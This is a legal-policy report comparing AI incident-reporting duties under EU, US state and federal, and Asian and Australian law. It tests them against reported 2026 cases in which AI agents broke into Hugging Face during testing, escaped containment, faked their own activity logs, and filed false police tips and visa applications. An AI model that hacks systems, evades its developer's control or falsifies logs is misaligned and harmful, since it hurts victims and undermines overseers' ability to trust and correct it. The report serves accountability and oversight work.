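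The announcement does not name Article 73, but its reporting duty probably also starts on 2 December 2027. The duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it would have little effect before the rules that classify systems as high-risk do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the same date for another postponed duty, which requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. A lawyer could still argue that the reporting duty started on time, since it is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems.

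### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

Article 55 already applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI provides models with systemic risk and has signed the Code, but lawyers still disagree about whether it had to report the break-in to the AI Office.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Herbosch is one of the 60 independent experts who serve in a personal capacity on the European Commission's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the attack arguably led to none of the listed harms. They cite Bastians and Herbosch's article for this, although it reaches the opposite conclusion about Hugging Face.

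On the wording of Article 3(49) alone, Fischer and Presta have the stronger case. Nobody has reported a death or injury. A platform for sharing AI models is hard to describe as critical infrastructure, and nobody has said the disruption was irreversible. Exposing personal data might infringe fundamental rights, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks did not expose any. Harm to property is most likely to qualify, because a company has to pay to investigate and rebuild its servers. The harm would still need to be serious, and under the approach in the draft guidance, damage that engineers can repair within weeks would count for less.

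The case for reporting is much stronger under the Code. Its five-day deadline covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", such as a cyberattack, even if no further harm results. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's non-binding guidance for general-purpose models also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

The five-day rule's wording does not limit it to cybersecurity breaches that also cause one of the four harms. A developer's lawyer could still argue for that limit, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. The Code would then only shorten the deadline for breaches that cause one of those harms. This reading is possible, but a signatory that had promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches would have trouble explaining why it had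 not reported one.

### Does it matter whose systems were breached?

The Code's other example of a cybersecurity breach is the removal of model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from their secure storage. Because this example concerns the developer's own security, someone could infer that the five-day limit applies only when the developer's systems are breached, and that an attack on another company is not a breach related to the model.

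The rest of the sentence suggests the opposite. Developers must report if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach. This wording fits a model attacking another company better than it fits a thief copying a model, since a stolen model usually does nothing to cause the theft. The Code also mentions cyberattacks without saying that the developer must be the victim.

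Even the narrow reading might cover part of this episode, because some agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers. It is unclear whether that was serious enough, because the Code does not define when a cybersecurity breach becomes serious.

### The exemption for research and testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the definition of harm, since both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in the real world, but it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems (MLex, 2026).

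A test arguably becomes a real-world test once the model acts on somebody else's servers, because a laboratory test needs less supervision only if its effects stay in the laboratory. But "testing in real-world conditions" ordinarily means a deliberate trial, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test in the laboratory. The Code covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which would include testing, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the Act.

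The duty to report may depend on which models were involved. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. This wording suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available, whereas MLex refers to "unreleased models". If one of the models was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exemption for models that are not.

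A developer could therefore legally leave a similar break-in unreported if only an unreleased model carried it out. The same applies to a break-in by a model whose developer has not signed the Code, if it causes none of the four harms. A failed attack, such as the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, would at most be a near miss. The false tip to the Philadelphia police involved no break-in and no obvious serious harm, so it would probably not qualify either. A developer that is unsure has good reason to file a short report anyway, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing and the five-day deadline may pass before the developer's lawyers agree on whether one is required.

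An August report by Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, links to the outlet's earlier story that OpenAI gave its notice under the AI Act. Giving notice under the Act does not show whether the law required it, since a cautious company would have sent the notice either way.

### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. According to Mätzler, the requests went to providers of general-purpose models, and those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. They were a general check on providers' compliance and came weeks after the incidents at several developers became public.

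Requests about the incidents themselves followed in October. On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day to discuss loss of control and whether people can still monitor new models.

Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient. Anthropic had thus given the AI Office material on its incidents by mid-October, although it mentioned no government in its public account in July. According to Uuk's summary, the Commission is asking how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies have changed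 their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It is also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). News outlets, however, have described this as an investigation, beginning with Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) on 14 October. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to open in December, or possibly in January, but the Commission had not announced any as of 6 December 2026.

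### Possible penalties

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, failing to report under Article 73 carries the same maximum fine. The firm adds that national authorities could order a product's withdrawal and that users might sue.

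A fine would take time under the procedure in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a set of rules in force since 10 August 2026. The Commission would first open proceedings and send preliminary findings. The company could then see the file and respond in writing. OpenAI has a further argument against a fine for anything it did or failed to do in July, because the Hugging Face break-in happened before the AI Office had any enforcement powers.

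The civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they join two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell in calling on EU leaders to use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Verification is especially important for reports of break-ins that the victims have not noticed.

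If the Commission opens proceedings, they may concern risk assessment rather than reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission could pursue that case without deciding whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, but it would still have to show that the exemption for research and testing does not apply, and legal experts have questioned whether it can.

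## What must developers report in the United States?

The United States has no federal law like Article 55. As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only US law in force that specifically requires frontier developers to report incidents. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover only very serious events. The federal government wants to hear about many more events, but so far it has relied on voluntary commitments and public statements.

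### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only a handful of models exceed this so far, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm adds that SB 53 covers any developer whose models Californians can use, wherever the developer is based.

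The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

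A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
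- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If an agent breaks into a company and causes $10 million of damage, that is therefore not a critical safety incident unless somebody is hurt or the agent also deceived its developer in the way described above.

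Under SB 53, the developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". The statute does not define discovery, so the period could start when an engineer notices the behaviour or when the company realises that it qualifies. SB 53 has no general exemption for research and testing, so it can apply to a model that the developer has never released.

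The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. Developers and members of the public can file confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer that learns more later can choose to file an amended report, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires regular updates and a final report.

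The developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. This duty applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent has taken over a hospital's ventilators but has not yet injured anyone or deceived the developer. The event does not fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident, so the 24-hour duty does not apply.

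Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The state might learn from them about behaviour that harmed nobody, such as a model getting round oversight inside the company, but the statute does not require the summaries to list individual events.

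A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum is at least 3%. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

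A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promises in the framework to report more than the statute requires, it could therefore be fined for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

Older texts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are still online, so anyone comparing state laws should check which version they are reading. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Counsel Stack, a legal database, carries two provisions that are not in the final act. One is a penalty of up to $10 million, on the page *§ 1422 — Violations* (2026), and the other is a reporting clause under which developers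 notify the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) repeats California's four kinds of critical safety incident and its computing and revenue thresholds. New York differs mainly in its deadline. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report. The period runs from when the developer determines that there has been a critical safety incident, or from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that there has been one.

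These two triggers can be days apart. If an engineer learns the essential facts on 12 June and the company's lawyers decide on 20 June that the event qualifies, the report is due on 15 June counting from the facts, or on 23 June counting from the decision. Because of the word "or", a developer could argue that either date is acceptable. The earlier date is safer, because counting from the decision would let a company postpone its deadline by delaying that decision.

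In New York, reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules, according to Wiley's alert, and it might use them to settle which trigger applies. New York has the same 24-hour duty and three-monthly summaries as California, but a developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule for the summaries. The New York State Senate's *§ 1427. Violations* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers face these penalties.

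### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also uses California's four kinds of incident. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The 72-hour reporting deadline always runs from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In the June example, the report would be due on 15 June, regardless of what the lawyers later decided.

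In Illinois, the developer must report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. In California and New York, an agency receives the report and may pass it to the attorney general. Because the Illinois attorney general can sue the developer and receives the report from the start, a company may involve its lawyers earlier there, even though it has only three days to report.

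Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The audits start in 2028 and cover large developers' safety frameworks and related disclosures. The reporting duty is in a different section of the act, so auditors do not have to check directly whether a company reported every incident. They might still find an unreported incident, because they examine whether the company follows its framework, including the part on responding to incidents.

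From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement that names three contacts. One of them answers the state's inquiries about the act, so officials would know whom to call after an incident. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
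| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Trigger | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
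| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face break-in

Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported his remark on 9 September, along with a statement from the office that the law was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable.

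The harm test explains most of this. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the break-in, or damage close to $1 billion. The EU's Code of Practice sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but SB 53 has no category for them.

The public broadcaster KQED gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The wording of the statute does not support this well. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, and only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing whether its models could find software vulnerabilities, so the exclusion would not apply unless the company had also designed the test to make the models deceive it.

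The break-in arguably did fit the fourth kind. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is an obvious way to deceive whoever monitors those logs. The agents' conduct would also need to have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. They had carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and both are on the statute's list of dangerous conduct. But the risk has to be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and these agents seem mainly to have been looking for information about how a test was scored.

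California's conclusion is defensible, but neither official remark quoted by Mission Local addresses the faked logs. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, and nothing in the office's later statement suggests that the office had reconsidered.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would require faster reports without making many more events reportable. But officials there do not have to follow California's interpretation. None of the three laws would clearly cover the Medicare breach, the visa applications or the false police tip, because nobody was injured and the developers have not said that the AI deceived their own staff.

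It is unclear whether SB 53 has produced any reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators. California may still have received reports, since these are confidential. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the first summary should show whether there were any.

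### Proposals to change SB 53

In August, OpenAI asked for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had once opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A general call for safeguards would not necessarily change the reporting threshold. To make another incident like the one involving Hugging Face clearly reportable, the legislature would have to drop the injury requirement for loss of control or add cyberattacks as a separate kind of incident.

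State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. Wiener has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have found problems before the company reported them.

Newsom's office replied to such criticism that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute provides for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. The required review covers only the definitions of "frontier developer", "large frontier developer" and "frontier model", and not the definition of "critical safety incident", which the Hugging Face case did not meet.

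In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. They want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. That purpose is hard to meet if the law did not cover the most informative event of its first year. Meanwhile, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over allegedly inadequate safeguards, according to Holtzclaw (2026) in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

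### The White House Accord and the October statement

President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments, not a statute or regulation, so breaking it carries no statutory penalty.

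The administration's language became much firmer ten days later. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, and on 9 October it told the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force's leaders replied the same day in a statement, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that "this notification and remediation process is not optional". They also expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help "any harmed Americans".

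The statement's phrase "incidents involving their models" could cover almost anything. It would include the visa applications and the false police tip, which would probably not meet any state's threshold. The statement does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name the office that should receive a report. A developer could not tell from it whether to report an agent that only read public pages on a government site, as OpenAI's agents did at the Census Bureau.

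Curi and colleagues also point out that the task force did not specify any enforcement mechanism or penalty. A task force cannot create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to make a rule under powers Congress had already given it. The task force spoke of companies' "obligations" and referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, but it addressed its demand to all AI companies, including those that had not signed the memorandum.

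A developer would still be unwise to ignore the statement. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the Force, and his agency can take action against companies that deceive consumers. If a company publicly promised to disclose incidents and then hid one, the commission might try to treat the broken promise as deception, though this would be an indirect and uncertain way to enforce a reporting duty.

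### The federal reporting process and incident practices

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and another co-chair, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer thinks this may be more important than the visa applications that prompted it. The assignment binds only the government, but it may eventually provide what the October statement lacked, starting with an address for reports.

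In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reported on the Force's first meeting on 16 October. If the 120 days run from mid-October, they end in mid-February 2027.

The day after the Force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including those that arise during training. Hoefer describes the practices as voluntary. They could still influence a court's view of what a careful company does.

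State law could also give federal guidance more force. California and New York may designate a federal guidance document as an alternative way to meet their own reporting duties, provided its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this option and then didn't follow the document would violate state law. General advice on handling incidents would probably not qualify, because the document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents.

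### The December deadlines for auditors

On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

These deadlines put the Accord into practice and, like the Accord, are voluntary. They come a year before Illinois's audit requirement, which will be binding. An outside auditor with access to logs might find an incident that the company had missed or kept to itself, but the finding could stay between the auditor and the company unless the auditor's terms provide for disclosure.

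### Does CIRCIA reach AI developers?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the main federal law on reporting cyberattacks across industries. Once the final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect, the law will require critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later planned to finish it in May 2026, so developers may need to check whether it is now in force.

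The proposed rule would cover most organisations above small-business size in 16 sectors, including information technology, as well as companies of any size that supply information technology to the federal government. It has no separate category for AI developers, but the largest would probably be covered on at least one of these grounds.

Even so, CIRCIA would do little to get the incidents of 2026 reported, because it requires a report from the organisation attacked. If its duties had applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face might have had to report, depending on its size and sector, but OpenAI would not have had to report merely because its agents were the attackers. A victim also cannot report a break-in it has not noticed, and several organisations in the 2026 cases had noticed nothing.

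CIRCIA is better suited to attacks by outsiders. If outsiders broke into a developer's network and stole its model weights, the developer, as the victim, might have to tell CISA within 72 hours. SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. It is less clear whether CIRCIA would cover what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, because the law applies to activity without lawful authority and OpenAI had set the agents to work itself.

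### The FRONTIER Act and state law

Congress could replace these state laws with a single federal reporting duty. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". The proposed FRONTIER Act includes a reporting clause for AI developers, but it is not law, so for now developers have to plan for the state requirements.

The effect of any federal law on state rules would depend on pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law overrides state law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. If Congress set only a minimum standard, a developer might have to report to the federal government as well as to California, New York and Illinois. If Congress expressly replaced state rules on frontier models, the 15-day and 72-hour duties would no longer apply, and developers would have to report an event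 like the Hugging Face incident only if it met the federal threshold.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. This exception could matter even if Congress does nothing. For example, an agency might hire a developer for classified work under a contract that bars the developer from telling anyone outside the federal government about incidents. If a critical safety incident occurred during that work, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the incident to California.

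## What do other governments require?

Outside the EU and the United States, governments learn about AI incidents in three main ways. South Korea has a law with duties specific to the largest AI models, and Australia has promised such a law. China relies mostly on a general duty to report cybersecurity incidents, sometimes within an hour. Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom rely on voluntary cooperation with developers, alongside ordinary privacy and cybersecurity laws.

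| Country | Reporting duty written for AI | Other duties that could apply | If nobody reports | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Safety results to the science ministry; a draft adds a report within 7 days of a serious incident | Hacking, 24 hours; leaks of personal data, 72 hours | Fines of up to 30 million won under the AI law, temporarily suspended | August 2026 |
| Australia | Proposed, with no deadline yet | Ransom payments, 72 hours; personal data breaches, as soon as practicable | "Significant penalties" proposed | November 2026 |
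| China | Illegal content from public generative AI services, with no limit in hours | Serious cybersecurity incidents, 1, 2 or 4 hours | Penalties for the company and responsible staff | End of 2025 |
| Japan | None | Leaks of personal data, about 3 to 5 days | No penalty under the AI law | End of 2025 |
| Singapore | None | Attacks on critical systems, 2 hours; personal data breaches, 3 days | Penalties under those laws | End of 2025 |
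| United Kingdom | None | Personal data breaches, 72 hours | Fines under data protection law | End of 2025 |

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). California uses the same figure. Operators of these systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

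Lawyers describe the scope differently. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, the draft decree covered a system only if it reached the computing threshold and also met criteria set by the minister, which would let the minister leave out a very large model. *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes drafts that also covered systems designated as frontier or high-risk, which would let the ministry add a smaller model.

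The deadlines are in a separate safety notice, which the ministry published in draft in September 2025. Baker Botts reports that a developer would have to submit its safety results at four points:

- three months after confirmation that the duties apply;
- one month after a material change or a new risk;
- seven days after a serious incident;
- every year after that.

The one-month report could cover unintended behaviour that has harmed nobody. For instance, if a developer found that its agents could leave a closed test environment, it might have to treat this as a new risk. Baker Botts does not specify whether the seven days start with the incident or with its discovery.

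The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the software industry group BSA asked the ministry to postpone it until the government had finished revising the act, in a comment titled *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026). A developer should therefore check whether the ministry has since issued the notice, and whether it kept the seven-day limit. The government approved a revised decree in July, but the official summary in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) covers public procurement, support for start-ups and similar matters, and does not mention incidents.

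The act also applies to foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea. According to the US International Trade Administration, a foreign company may need a representative in the country if it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue in South Korea of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users there. The largest developers probably meet at least one of these tests. It is less clear whether the act applies to an agent that breaks into a Korean server while its developer is still testing it and it has no Korean users.

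Enforcement has been light so far. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that in December 2025 the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly and temporarily suspend fines. The suspension was to last at least a year, so it would end in January 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the maximum fine in the act as passed is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer.

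Some critics consider the law too strict, and others consider it too weak. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the computing threshold as blunt and the reporting as "process-heavy". A commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP calls the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic", because the government postponed the consequences and put industrial growth first. These criticisms can both be true, since a law can require a lot of paperwork and still have little effect on a company that ignores it.

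Other Korean laws may apply to the same event. Online service providers must report hacking within 24 hours, and companies must tell the privacy regulator about serious leaks of personal data within 72 hours. Both duties concern a company's own systems or data, so they would mostly fall on the victim of an AI agent's break-in.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's government changed its position during 2026. In April, it told a Senate committee that "established laws" would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026). The Medicare breach, which became public in September, showed that existing reporting duties were poorly suited to an intrusion by a developer's own agent.

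Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires reports of ransom payments. Businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million, and those responsible for certain critical infrastructure, must tell the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, within 72 hours of paying, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). OpenAI's agent did not demand a ransom. Australia's privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information, but the government said the agent had not reached any personal information.

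On 25 September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new Australian AI laws from 2027 might require companies to report security breaches by their products. The government commissioned a review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which worked with the country's cybersecurity bodies, its AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

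PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government, whose incident procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed for an event like this. Officials were unsure whether the breach was anything new, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough.

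The third of the review's 18 recommendations is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The review calls for close cooperation with developers because they see the most of their models' behaviour. It also calls for "meaningful consequences" for harmful conduct.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. This did not create a reporting duty, because the recommendation was only to consider one, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The same day, however, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and legislation that would require frontier developers operating in Australia to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", with significant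 penalties for breaking the rules, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

Reporting is one of six proposed standards. Developers would also have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, allow independent assessment of their models, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that the government plans to put the standards into a wider bill that also covers copyright and data centres' use of renewable energy. Disputes over those subjects could delay the reporting duty.

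It is not yet clear what developers would have to report. The review's term "misaligned behaviour" could include incidents like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no hacking. So's account of the standards mentions only cybersecurity incidents, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) refers to "AI security breaches". If the bill uses the narrower wording, a developer might not have to report a false witness statement to an Australian police force. The announcement also does not specify whether the duty would cover models that a company uses only internally, like the agent in the Medicare breach.

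OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wants companies to train models in the country and sees Australia's copyright licensing rules as the main barrier. The review similarly recommends encouraging developers to do research in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. A regulator can fine a foreign company, but it may struggle to inspect logs and interview engineers in California.

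The government is also considering changes to criminal law. The review recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the options include a "failure to prevent" offence. A company can be guilty of this type of offence for not stopping certain conduct, even if it never intended that conduct. This could solve a problem with hacking laws, which usually require intent, but it might also make a developer more reluctant to volunteer an account of what its agent did.

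### China's deadlines in hours

China's national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents have been in force since 1 November 2025. They set different deadlines for different organisations, as the English translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* shows:

- operators of critical information infrastructure must report to the cybersecurity agency and the police within one hour;
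- organisations attached to central government agencies must report to their agency's cyberspace office within two hours;
- other network operators must report to the provincial cyberspace agency within four hours.

The rules also set a half-hour limit for the authorities. If a power company learns at 9am that intruders have shut down part of its control system, it has until 10am to report. If the incident is in one of the two most serious categories, the agency that receives the report then has half an hour to pass it to the national authorities.

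In China, operators must report only incidents in the top three of four severity levels. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), a law firm summary, gives the example of an incident affecting the personal information of more than a million people, and notes that the rules apply to both foreign and domestic operators in China. The reporting period probably starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*, which bases this on earlier official guidance.

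An operator that does not yet understand the cause can first report the systems involved, the time and place, the impact, and what it has done in response. It then has 24 hours to add the rest, including its analysis of the cause. It must report important new findings immediately and, within 30 days of resolving the incident, send a full account that includes who was responsible and what it has learned.

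These short deadlines let the authorities warn other organisations while an attack is still going on. But operators have little time to judge how severe an incident is, and a developer would rarely know within four hours whether an intruder, a software fault or its own agent caused it.

The procedures do not mention AI, but their definition of an incident covers some AI failures. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the cause can be a defect or failure in software or hardware as well as an attack. An AI system that corrupts a hospital's records could therefore cause a reportable incident without any intruder. A near miss does not qualify, because an incident must actually harm networks, systems or data and adversely affect the country, society or the economy.

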